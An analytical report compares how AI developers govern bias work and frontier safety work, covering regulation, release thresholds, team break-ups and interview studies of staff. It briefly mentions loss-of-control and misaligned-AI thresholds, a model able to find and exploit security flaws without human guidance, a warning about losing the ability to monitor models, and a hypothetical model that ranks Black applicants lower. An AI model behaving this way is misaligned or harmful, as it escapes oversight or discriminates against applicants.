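Discrimination law usually applies to decisions about people, so an employer is generally liable for discriminatory rejections even if it bought the software that ranked the applicants. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires employers and employment agencies to obtain an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools every year. It places no duty on the developer of a language model inside such a tool.

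The EU's AI Act divides duties between the provider, which puts a system on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Article 17 also requires them to run a quality management system, including arrangements for resources and an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff. Deployers must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

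The accountability framework is the nearest counterpart to the Code's four responsibilities, but Article 17 doesn't require a board committee or an executive independent of the product. It also doesn't cover much of what a large model developer does, because it applies to a system's provider. Microsoft would be the provider of a hiring system it sold itself, but if it only supplied a general model to another company that built one, that company would usually be the provider.

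EU lawmakers have postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The Commission could therefore enforce the rules on systemic risk 16 months before the first providers need an accountability framework for bias.

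### ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST

Two voluntary standards cover both bias and severe harm. One is ISO/IEC 42001, published internationally in 2023, which describes a management system for AI, meaning the policies, roles and regular checks an organisation uses to control its AI work. Under the standard, senior management has to assign responsibility and authority, provide resources, arrange impartial internal audits and review the results. The standard also lists controls for reporting concerns and for assessing effects on individuals and society.

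A company can pay an outside body to certify that it meets the standard. The certificate covers only the activities the company chose to include. It concerns the management system, so it isn't evidence that a particular model is fair or safe.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in the same year. Its "Govern" function covers organisation, while the other three, Map, Measure and Manage, cover finding and handling particular risks. Under Govern, a company documents roles and lines of communication, trains its staff and makes executives responsible for decisions about AI risk. NIST's 2024 guide to applying the framework to generative AI lists both harmful bias and information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as risks. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended removing references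 to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework, which could weaken its coverage of bias.

Neither standard specifies which team should hold the roles, so a company could assign them to one central office, as Microsoft largely does, or spread them across its product groups.

### Do the rules strengthen the separation?

The laws probably encourage developers slightly to separate responsible-AI work from frontier safety work. None of them requires separate teams, but the frontier laws give legal support only to frontier safety work. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons, certain crimes by an unsupervised model or loss of control. That definition would not cover a hiring model that unfairly rejected a million people.

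The Code gives developers more room to treat bias as a systemic risk. It names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. But the European Commission also lists non-discrimination among the subjects to consider when looking for other risks, and "discriminatory bias" among the possible sources of systemic risk. A developer could decide that large-scale discrimination by its model qualifies, and its fairness staff would then have the same claim to resources as its weapons specialists. However, a systemic risk must be specific to the most capable models, and bias also occurs in far less capable ones, such as the face-analysis systems in *Gender Shades*.

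A manager who has to cut jobs therefore has more legal reason to keep the capability testers than the fairness auditors. I doubt this explains much of why the two groups are separate now, since they were separate before any of these laws existed, but it makes them less likely to merge on equal terms.

### Could a company still dissolve a team?

These rules protect the work to varying degrees, but under all of them a company can break up the group that does the work if it finds other people to do it.

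| Rule | Legal force | What a company should do after dissolving a frontier safety team |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way of complying with a binding law | Reassign the responsibilities, resource them and send the AI Office the updated framework |
| California, SB 53 | Binding | Publish a revised framework with reasons, if the change to it is material |
| New York, RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Update the framework, if the change to it is material |
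| Illinois, SB 315 | Binding from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Satisfy the auditor that its controls still work |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Give the checking of controls to another internal team |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with optional certification | Reassign the roles, or risk losing its certificate |
| NIST framework | Voluntary | Document the new roles |

The penalties differ greatly. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's law caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers. Because that fine is so small relative to revenue, the duty to explain a reorganisation publicly may be a stronger deterrent.

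The law requires even less for responsible-AI teams. Microsoft could repeat its 2023 layoff of the Ethics and Society team today without breaching any of the frontier laws, because that team's work on artists and product design was unrelated to catastrophic risk. Once the EU's high-risk duties apply, Microsoft would have to show who is accountable for each high-risk system it sells, but it could name only product managers.

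## What do reporting lines show about which risks come first?

In their published policies, the large developers commit their leaders more firmly to dealing with catastrophic risks than with bias. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta have all published thresholds for severe harm, such as help with a biological weapon, and have said, at least in part, who must respond. None of them has published a comparable threshold for bias in a frontier model. But a better explanation for the break-ups of teams is that leaders wanted to release products quickly and gave up whatever competed with that.

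### Four signs of priority

A company's assurance that it takes a risk seriously is hard to test. An outsider can, however, look for four things in its published rules:

- A named owner is a person or committee that has to answer for the risk. A phrase like "relevant teams" doesn't count, because nobody in particular is at fault if the work stops.
- A written threshold gives staff something fixed to compare with a test result.
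- Authority to stop a release has to belong to someone who can use it when the product's managers object.
- A route to the board means that directors hear about a serious finding even if the executives would prefer to keep it to themselves.

A release gate combines a threshold with the authority to enforce it. A threshold that no one can enforce is only advice, and without a threshold, a delay depends on how willing one person is to argue about the launch.

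### Which risks have a release gate?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most clearly worded conditions for release. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It may not release a model that reaches the High level in any of them until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the Critical level, it needs safeguards even during development. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

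The table applies the four signs to all five companies. The Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta rows describe texts from 2025, which those companies may have revised since.

| Framework | Risks with a threshold | Owner | Who can stop a release | Route to the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them |
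| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Responsible scaling officer | Chief executive and scaling officer | The board receives every Risk Report, usually after the decision |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research; loss of control | Several councils | A governance body that Google does not single out | None set out |
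| Microsoft, February 2025 | Weapons; cyber; advanced autonomy | Natasha Crampton, for the framework itself | Unnamed executive officers or their delegates | General board oversight |
| Meta, February 2025 | Chemical and biological; cyber | No named person | A "leadership team" | None set out |

Every company has a threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic is the only one without a threshold for cyberattacks, although its Frontier Red Team tests for that risk. Staff can evidently spend a good deal of time on a risk that has no threshold, and the same could be true of bias.

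Anthropic's thresholds also have weaker consequences than they once did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the company's first policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Otherwise, crossing a threshold leads mainly to stronger protections, a published analysis and a decision by two executives.

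OpenAI's gate has already affected a launch. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that its Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI confirmed the rating two weeks later. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Astra therefore needed stronger safeguards than any earlier OpenAI model.

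However, the rule OpenAI was applying had a gap. The 2025 text requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but it doesn't specify any. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that version, had already pointed this out. On the day OpenAI reported the early evidence about Astra, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. OpenAI was still working out which safeguards would be sufficient when it already had a model waiting for release. The threshold did slow Astra down, but the gap left the company a lot of discretion.

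### Where does bias appear instead?

Companies mostly deal with bias through product reviews, usage policies and system cards, the reports that accompany a new model and describe how it performed. Anthropic refers concerns other than catastrophic risk to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. Google checks projects against its AI Principles, and Meta relies on its largely automated review of new features. Bias results in a system card are useful to customers and researchers, but a company can report them without first deciding what score would make it hold the model back.

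Microsoft comes closest to making bias a condition of release. Its 2022 Responsible AI Standard requires product teams to write down release criteria for fairness, such as the largest difference in performance they will accept between groups. Each team sets its own figures, which Microsoft doesn't routinely publish. Outsiders can't tell whether the rule has ever stopped a launch.

OpenAI leaves bias out of its Preparedness Framework because the framework tracks only dangers that meet five criteria. There must be a plausible path to the harm, and staff must be able to measure the ability that causes it. The harm must be severe, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. It must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way or on the same scale with the tools of 2021.

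Staff can easily measure whether a model marks down Black job applicants, but the harm isn't new, because employers were using biased screening software before 2021. It probably isn't irremediable either, since the developer can correct the model and a court can award compensation. It would also be unlikely to count as severe. If a biased model cost a million applicants $10,000 each, the total would be $10 billion, which is a great deal of harm but still far below hundreds of billions.

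OpenAI says it set a high threshold for its framework so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. That is reasonable for a single framework, but ranking harms by how likely they are to affect a person this year, rather than by how bad the worst case is, would put bias much nearer the top.

Written rules also make failures easier to see. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It had also left some basic methods out of its tests, so it might have underestimated what the model could do. The delay was trivial, but outsiders know about it only because the policy had set a deadline. Bias testing has few public deadlines, so delays there are harder to see.

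### How persuasion lost its gate

OpenAI once treated the power to persuade people as a catastrophic risk. In the first version of its framework, in December 2023, it promised to rate models before and after safeguards in four risk categories: persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI could release a model only if the model rated medium or lower in all four after safeguards. In 2024, it rated GPT-4o above low only in persuasion.

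In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it said it would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec (a description of how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning with its tools, and investigations of misuse. It argued that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. The headline of Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) described the company as no longer seeing mass manipulation as a critical risk.

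Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that the need for a wider response didn't excuse OpenAI from doing its own part. He quoted the old Critical threshold for persuasion, which described content strong enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI's argument works fairly well for a slanted election leaflet, but much less well for the ability to produce such content, which could plausibly lead to severe harm. OpenAI could also have taken a middle course and moved persuasion to a list of subjects for further research, as it did with nuclear risks in the same revision.

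Google DeepMind did the opposite in September 2025, five months after OpenAI's change, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework. The two companies had access to much the same public research, so they probably disagreed more about priorities, or about what a test could usefully measure, than about the facts.

Persuasion has since returned to OpenAI's documents, but no longer as a condition for release. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU. One of the four risks it covers is harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference. OpenAI sets three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after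 release may work better than testing a model beforehand. OpenAI probably brought manipulation back because the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to examine it.

According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, including honesty and human agency. The company said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text. People were already using those models, so the Model Spec describes what OpenAI is aiming for and doesn't set a condition for release.

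### Two findings at OpenAI

Suppose OpenAI is testing a new model two weeks before launch and gets two results on the same day, one for each kind of risk. In the first test, the model helps people with basic scientific training solve a laboratory problem that would otherwise have stopped them from producing a known pathogen. In the second, a tester gives the model 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. In 580 pairs, the model gives the lower rank to the CV whose name suggests a Black applicant. If names made no difference, the number would be about 500 and would almost never reach 580 by chance.

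Under OpenAI's published process, staff include the biology result in a Capabilities Report, which they send to the Safety Advisory Group. A model reaches the High threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Help with only one step may not meet the threshold. OpenAI tests five stages, from the first idea to the release of the biological agent, and the advisory group can ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory experiment.

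If the group concludes that the model is above the High threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It might cover how reliably the model refuses dangerous requests, how OpenAI monitors users, and who gets access. The group then recommends whether to launch, and the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides. The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. For a major launch, OpenAI says it will publish the scope of its tests, its reasons for going ahead and, for a model above that threshold, information about the safeguards, though it may redact some of this.

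There is no comparable published sequence for the CV result, and no numerical limit applies. The tester would presumably tell a manager in Safety Systems or the staff who decide how the model should behave. OpenAI's usage policies do not let customers automate high-stakes employment decisions without human review, but they don't govern whether OpenAI may release the model. Whoever manages the launch probably decides whether to retrain it. The Preparedness Framework does not require anyone to tell the advisory group or the board's committee about the result.

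OpenAI has reported tests for social stereotypes in some system cards, and it has studied whether ChatGPT answers people differently depending on their names. So it might well publish the CV result. But it hasn't promised to publish it, or to explain why it released a model that did badly.

The difference matters most if neither repair will be ready in time. Sam Altman could still launch despite the biology result, because OpenAI's leaders can make decisions without the advisory group. They appoint its members for one-year terms, and the group tries to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". But if the group had objected, Altman would be overruling a documented recommendation. Employees can ask for a summary of it, and directors can demand an explanation. By contrast, he could launch with the CV problem without making an exception to any published rule.

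OpenAI might still fix the CV problem first, because it is probably easier to correct than a weakness that determined attackers will try to exploit. We can learn from the process which finding employees can ignore without leaving much of a record, but not how much individual employees care about either one.

Ethics staff also have no formal part in changing these rules. OpenAI's governance framework lists who may propose revisions, including the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel. Chloé Bakalar was still OpenAI's ethics lead when the company published that list in May 2026, but her post isn't on it.

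### Catastrophic risk first, or speed first?

The simplest explanation for these rules is that companies put catastrophic risk above bias. If so, we would expect them to have protected frontier safety staff while cutting ethics staff. A rival explanation is that companies put product speed above both risks. In that case, we would expect either kind of team to have suffered when it slowed a launch or needed something that a product team also wanted.

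The written rules fit the first explanation well, but the history of the teams doesn't. Microsoft laid off its Ethics and Society team in March 2023, six months before Anthropic published the first version of its policy. Microsoft had little frontier safety work of its own then, so it can't have been choosing between that and responsible-AI work on roughly equal terms. OpenAI had both kinds of work and has one of the most detailed sets of gates, yet it broke up its Superalignment team after ten months.

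The evidence for speed is more direct, and includes John Montgomery's recorded remarks to Microsoft's ethics staff and Jan Leike's complaint that OpenAI put products before safety. The Next Web reports that in 2026 Altman told OpenAI's staff to cut back on "side quests" and focus on the core ChatGPT business. The cuts also affected product teams, as OpenAI closed Sora, its video app. A company narrowing its work before a stock market listing may cut a safety team for much the same reason it cuts a video app.

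Still, developers don't always put speed first. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and in November 2026 it said that it had paused internal training and that its new safety requirements were slowing releases. It had strong reasons to be careful after the Hugging Face attack, but a company that cared only about speed would have found a way to release Astra.

Concerns about bias have also occasionally stopped a product, so bias does not always come last. Google withheld its Imagen model in 2022 partly because of stereotypes, and in February 2024 it suspended Gemini's ability to make pictures of people after complaints about how it depicted race. Google suspended the Gemini feature only after public ridicule, but within weeks of its launch.

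Speed therefore better explains what happened to most of the teams, although ordinary cost-cutting accounts for part of it, especially at Meta and Twitter. The priority given to catastrophic risk better explains the rules. Both explanations can hold, because a company can break up a team and keep its threshold. Separating them properly would require a different kind of case, such as a launch where executives knew about a serious bias problem and a serious capability problem and had time to fix only one. No company has published enough about its decisions for outsiders to identify such a case.

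### How long did the teams last?

Comparing how long each kind of team survived is another way to look for priorities. The table covers the dissolved teams, plus Preparedness, which OpenAI says still exists. It leaves out Google's Responsible Innovation team because 90% of its members moved together.

| Team | Kind of work | Period | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | Responsible AI | 2020 or earlier to March 2023 | At least 2 years |
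| Meta, Responsible Innovation | Responsible AI and other product harms | 2018 to September 2022 | About 4 years |
| Meta, Responsible AI | Responsible AI | About 2019 to November 2023 | About 4 years |
| Twitter, machine-learning ethics | Responsible AI | Start unclear, to November 2022 | Less than 2 years under Rumman Chowdhury |
| OpenAI, Superalignment | Frontier safety | July 2023 to May 2024 | 10 months |
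| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | Advice on advanced AI | Start not public, to October 2024 | Unknown |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's mission | September 2024 to early 2026 | About 16 months |
| OpenAI, Preparedness (disputed) | Frontier safety | October 2023 to July 2026, if the Financial Times is right | About 33 months, or still running |

There are too few clear cases to conclude much from how long the teams lasted. The responsible-AI teams appear to have lasted longer than the safety teams, which is the opposite of what one would expect if companies favoured catastrophic risk. Superalignment and Mission Alignment lasted 13 months on average. Adding Preparedness raises the average to nearly 20, but whether it belongs in the count depends on which account one believes, the Financial Times's or OpenAI's. Mission Alignment arguably shouldn't count as a safety team, and without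 it and Preparedness only Superalignment is left.

The frontier teams were also newer, which limited how long they could have lasted. A team founded in July 2023 would have been only 40 months old in November 2026, even if the company had left it intact, and both of Meta's teams lasted longer than that. Moreover, every frontier team in the table belonged to OpenAI, so any difference may come from how that company is run.

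The biggest problem with a list of dissolved teams is that it excludes the ones that survived. Microsoft has had its AI Red Team since 2018, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic both have alignment researchers who have stayed through several reorganisations. A fair comparison would need the founding date and fate of every team of both kinds, including those that never made the news.

### What reporting lines leave out

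Published charts and frameworks go out of date quickly. In May 2026 OpenAI listed a head of preparedness among the people who could propose changes to its new framework. The Financial Times reported that the preparedness team was gone by the end of July. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July. The frameworks compared above were published up to seventeen months apart, so a company that looks weak on one of the four signs may just have published earlier.

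A prominent team may also have little power. An OpenAI co-founder helped lead the Superalignment team, and the company publicly promised it computing power, but the team still struggled to get chips. None of the four signs measures a team's budget. Outsiders would learn more from how often a team's requests succeeded, but companies rarely publish that.

Outsiders may underestimate a company's work on bias when it sits in a legal or compliance department. A lawyer who warns that a hiring product breaks discrimination law may stop it with one email, and the company will normally keep that advice confidential. When Google moved its Responsible Innovation group into the Office of Compliance and Integrity in 2022, the group may have become harder for product managers to ignore, even though it looked less like an ethics team from outside. Public evidence is therefore skewed towards teams that publish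 research and explain their work, and can easily omit people who block launches privately.

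## What do studies of the people in these teams find?

Responsible-AI staff have mostly told researchers that they could advise product teams but not overrule them, so their success depended heavily on whom they knew and how well they argued. Frontier safety staff have made some of the same complaints, although mostly in open letters, resignation statements and testimony. Both sets of accounts describe what happens when a reviewer asks for more time before a launch, which organisation charts don't show.

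### The main studies

In an early study, *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked commercial product teams what they needed to make their systems fairer. Academics were mostly offering algorithms to measure or reduce bias, but the teams also wanted help with collecting and choosing data. Engineers working on a smile detector, for example, needed more photographs of older people rather than a new algorithm.

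In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues worked with practitioners to design a fairness checklist. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) examined how a company's structure helps or hinders responsible-AI work. Rumman Chowdhury, one of its co-authors, later led Twitter's ethics team. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed "ethics entrepreneurs", their term for staff who lack formal authority and so have to win support person by person. In *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues asked software engineers in general about their ethical concerns and what they could do about them.

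| Study | First published | Method | Participants | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holstein and colleagues | 2018 | Interviews and an anonymous survey | 35 interviewed, 267 surveyed | Research tools often didn't match what product teams needed |
| Madaio and colleagues | 2020 | Joint design of a checklist | 48 | A checklist can support individual advocates, but people may misuse it |
| Rakova and colleagues | 2020 | Interviews and a workshop | 26 interviewed, in 19 organisations | Most organisations acted only under outside pressure |
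| Ali and colleagues | 2023 | Interviews and about 40 hours of observation | 25 interviewed, four of them outside responsible AI | Launches, metrics and reorganisations got in the way of ethics work |
| Widder and colleagues | 2023 | Survey and interviews | 115 surveyed, 21 interviewed | Even fairly powerful engineers often couldn't resolve their concerns |

### From launch dates to lost relationships

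The interviews suggest that the obstacles to responsible-AI work begin with the launch date. In the companies that Ali and colleagues studied, leaders set launch dates to beat investors' expectations, and product managers controlled the time and money. A reviewer who wanted new data labels or a proper fairness test had to persuade a product manager to set aside time and money for it. Few people opposed the work in principle. One former employee of a large company said that nobody was hostile, but teams felt pressure to get the product out. Another said that no vice president would defend the ethics team for "getting in the way of somebody's product launch".

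Product teams often asked for a review only after they had trained the model, when a serious objection could make them miss a deadline. Interviewees had better experiences when they joined at the design stage, and Microsoft's Judgment Call game was also based on the idea of starting that early.

A reviewer could still try to show that a delay was justified, but it is hard to measure harm that didn't happen. A doctoral student told Ali and colleagues that he had interned at a company whose business depended on user engagement. His team had to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful part of its platform alone than by slowing that part down. He didn't think he had seen any evidence that strong there.

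Suppose a two-week delay for a review would cost $1 million in sales and a public scandal would cost $20 million. The delay pays for itself only if the review lowers the chance of a scandal by at least five percentage points. Nobody has the data to tell whether the reduction would be three points or eight, whereas the lost sales will appear in the quarterly results. If no scandal follows, the manager can't tell whether the review prevented one. The calculation also leaves out any harm that doesn't cost the company money.

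Eleven of the 26 people whom Rakova and colleagues interviewed did responsible-AI work outside their official jobs, and one said that many volunteers had trouble fitting it into their performance evaluations. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model that was close to deployment.

Without authority or convincing numbers, staff relied on persuasion. One of Ali's interviewees tried to find out who had the most influence on a product team, so that he could have that person in the room when he presented his results. Another rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and offered to help make a better product instead. One of Rakova's interviewees sent screenshots of bad algorithmic results to important colleagues. Others asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out.

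Ethics staff had uneven success in persuading other teams. Ali and colleagues found that they put more effort into teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on teams that were indifferent or annoyed. The products whose managers cared least may well have received the least scrutiny as a result. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible-AI or AI ethics team at their company.

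A reorganisation can then undo much of this effort. The doctoral student had three bosses in a three-month internship and couldn't access the knowledge he needed to avoid repeating old projects. Ali and colleagues infer that frequent reorganisations could also disrupt the relationships that ethics staff depended on. This is plausible, but it is the least well-supported step in the argument, because they don't report any case of a safeguard failing after a reviewer lost an ally.

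If these findings are right, dispersing a team does harm beyond the lost jobs. When Microsoft dispersed its Ethics and Society team in October 2022, most members kept jobs at the company, but a designer who had learned to trust one of them might no longer have had a reason to call. However, staff who moved into a product team could build new and perhaps closer relationships there.

The people who kept objecting also took personal risks. One interviewee had started the AI ethics work at his company, but he left because he expected to become a whistleblower if a problem surfaced near a launch, and he saw no protection if he did. Many of the other interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as a warning, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds.

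### What would give staff more power?

A formal process could make the work depend less on personal relationships. According to the abstract reproduced by the Inclusive Design Research Centre, Madaio, Stark and colleagues found that a checklist could turn improvised work into a regular process and strengthen individual advocates. Ali's interviewees had mixed feelings about checklists. They didn't expect a form to change a product, but it could bring the product to an expert who might change it. A few worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of development and committee approval for sensitive uses, and they usually liked this arrangement.

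Rakova and colleagues presented their early results at a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where 13 groups discussed an imaginary company with typical problems. One recommendation was to let people at several levels of an organisation veto a project. The participants had chosen to attend because they cared about the subject, so they could be expected to want more power for people like themselves. Still, a veto would address the main complaint in the interviews more directly than another fairness tool would.

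For *It's about power* (2023), Widder and colleagues studied participants from five continents, including people in non-profits, contractors and firms outside the technology industry. Insecure personal circumstances and employers' incentives limited what participants could do, often even when they were relatively powerful engineers. The paper concludes that employees need help to build collective power as well as to recognise ethical problems.

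Such concerns are common among developers. IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a 2024 survey, analysed by researchers in Oslo, in which over half of 421 developers had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. A lack of concern outside the ethics teams is therefore a poor explanation for why the work stalls.

### Have conditions improved?

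The most useful recent source is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and three of the nine also worked on Holstein's study. The review reports progress. In the earlier studies, fairness testing was usually improvised and often began because one employee cared about it. Since 2023, researchers have more often found dedicated jobs, regular tests and formal review boards. In some companies, good documentation now counts towards a person's performance targets.

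The review includes a study by Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought people had begun to take AI ethics more seriously. This is better evidence of change than most of the review's comparisons, which are between different groups interviewed some years apart.

This progress came while Microsoft, Meta and Google were breaking up or moving their teams. Both can be true because the studies cover many other companies, and a company can add procedures while it removes specialists. Google, for example, reported more ethics reviews in 2023 and then split its Responsible Innovation team.

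Checklists have had a similar history. Practitioners rarely used them in their daily work when Madaio and Stark's study appeared. By 2024, data scientists and product managers were rewriting checklist items to fit their own tools and routines, according to Deng and colleagues' summary of *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, a later paper by Madaio, Chen and colleagues.

However, more than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies often give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. That total combines old and new studies, so it doesn't show whether the problem is shrinking. But participants in studies from 2024 and 2025 still complained that they had time only for superficial bias tests. Many practitioners also feared that their work was becoming a box-ticking exercise.

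Some practitioners interviewed for *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) described "ethical fatigue", the strain of keeping up a moral commitment that their employer undervalues or only pretends to share. Women and members of racial minorities reported more strain when colleagues expected them to speak for everyone not represented on the team.

### What do frontier safety staff say?

Researchers have done far fewer systematic studies of frontier safety staff. Deng and colleagues, who collected studies until August 2025, list OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the places researchers still need to study. The best-known evidence comes from employees who chose to speak publicly.

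In June 2024, 13 people signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. A few weeks earlier, Vox had reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would stop doing this.

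The signatories argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that confidentiality agreements prevented staff from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves. Ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough, they wrote, because it mainly covers illegal conduct, and many of the dangers they had in mind were still unregulated. They asked companies for four commitments:

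- to stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- to support a culture of open criticism
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the letter in its discussion of whistleblowers. California's SB 53 later gave some staff legal protection for reporting catastrophic risks.

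In September 2024 William Saunders, who had signed the letter and had worked on Superalignment, testified to a US Senate subcommittee. He said that OpenAI had put fast deployment ahead of rigour, and that for long periods security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal the company's most advanced models. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team, testified at the same hearing.

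Some frontier staff describe their employers differently. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants from frontier companies said that their colleagues regularly discussed the danger of AI systems improving themselves, and that their leaders encouraged these discussions. But the participants were AI researchers, not necessarily safety staff, and a company can encourage discussion without letting anyone delay a model.

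The nearest thing to fieldwork on these teams is a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, summarised in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026). They observed the wider AI safety community through its forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, and found that its close networks gave it influence but risked making its members think too much alike. Such a network could help a safety researcher win an argument inside a company, though the study didn't examine company departments.

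Research habits probably explain part of the gap. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified 2,182 papers on AI safety and found that only about 1% study people, while nearly all rely on automated measurements. Interviews are much more common in research on ethics and on how people use computers, and those researchers mostly studied staff they already knew.

### How do the complaints compare?

Responsible-AI staff and frontier safety staff both say their employers put speed first. The remark about vice presidents and product launches is close to Jan Leike's complaint when he left OpenAI. Both groups also describe shortages. Responsible-AI staff mostly lacked time, colleagues and labelled data, while OpenAI's Superalignment team lacked computing power.

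Responsible-AI interviewees tend to blame product managers and quarterly targets, while frontier safety staff more often criticise a company's top leaders. This may reflect a difference in rank, since OpenAI's chief scientist helped lead Superalignment. It may also come from the kind of source, because interviewers ask about a person's working week, while people who resign in public want to explain why they left.

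Responsible-AI staff often lack an agreed standard. Engineers who tried fairness tools asked Ali's interviewees whether they should aim for 80% or 85%, and there was often no clear answer. Frontier safety staff at several companies work from written thresholds, so they more often complain that the company may not follow its own rules or may no longer be able to detect a problem. Tomek Korbak, for example, warned that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models.

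People in both kinds of team fear speaking out. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) gives several reasons why employees of frontier companies might censor themselves with an outside reviewer, including that they may worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement and may lose money if a release is delayed or the company's value falls. Owning shares probably makes the financial reason stronger at a fast-growing AI company than at most employers.

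These fears are reasonable. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that speaking up harmed the person's career prospects in 43–57% of cases. Over time, whistleblowers tended to take their concerns to more independent, outside recipients. Companies could reassure staff in their written policies, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave eight of 12 developers scores of 10% or less for risk culture. OpenAI's framework included a whistleblower policy without a promise not to retaliate.

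The two groups' concerns also overlap more than their departments do. The signatories of the 2024 letter listed deeper inequality, misinformation and loss of control among the dangers of AI.

### How reliable are these accounts?

The interview studies are better evidence of how ethics work gets blocked than of how often this happens. In the study by Rakova and her colleagues, 14 of 26 interviewees worked on responsible AI alone. Even with a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 71%. But the researchers found participants partly through referrals, so the sample may overrepresent people who knew and agreed with one another.

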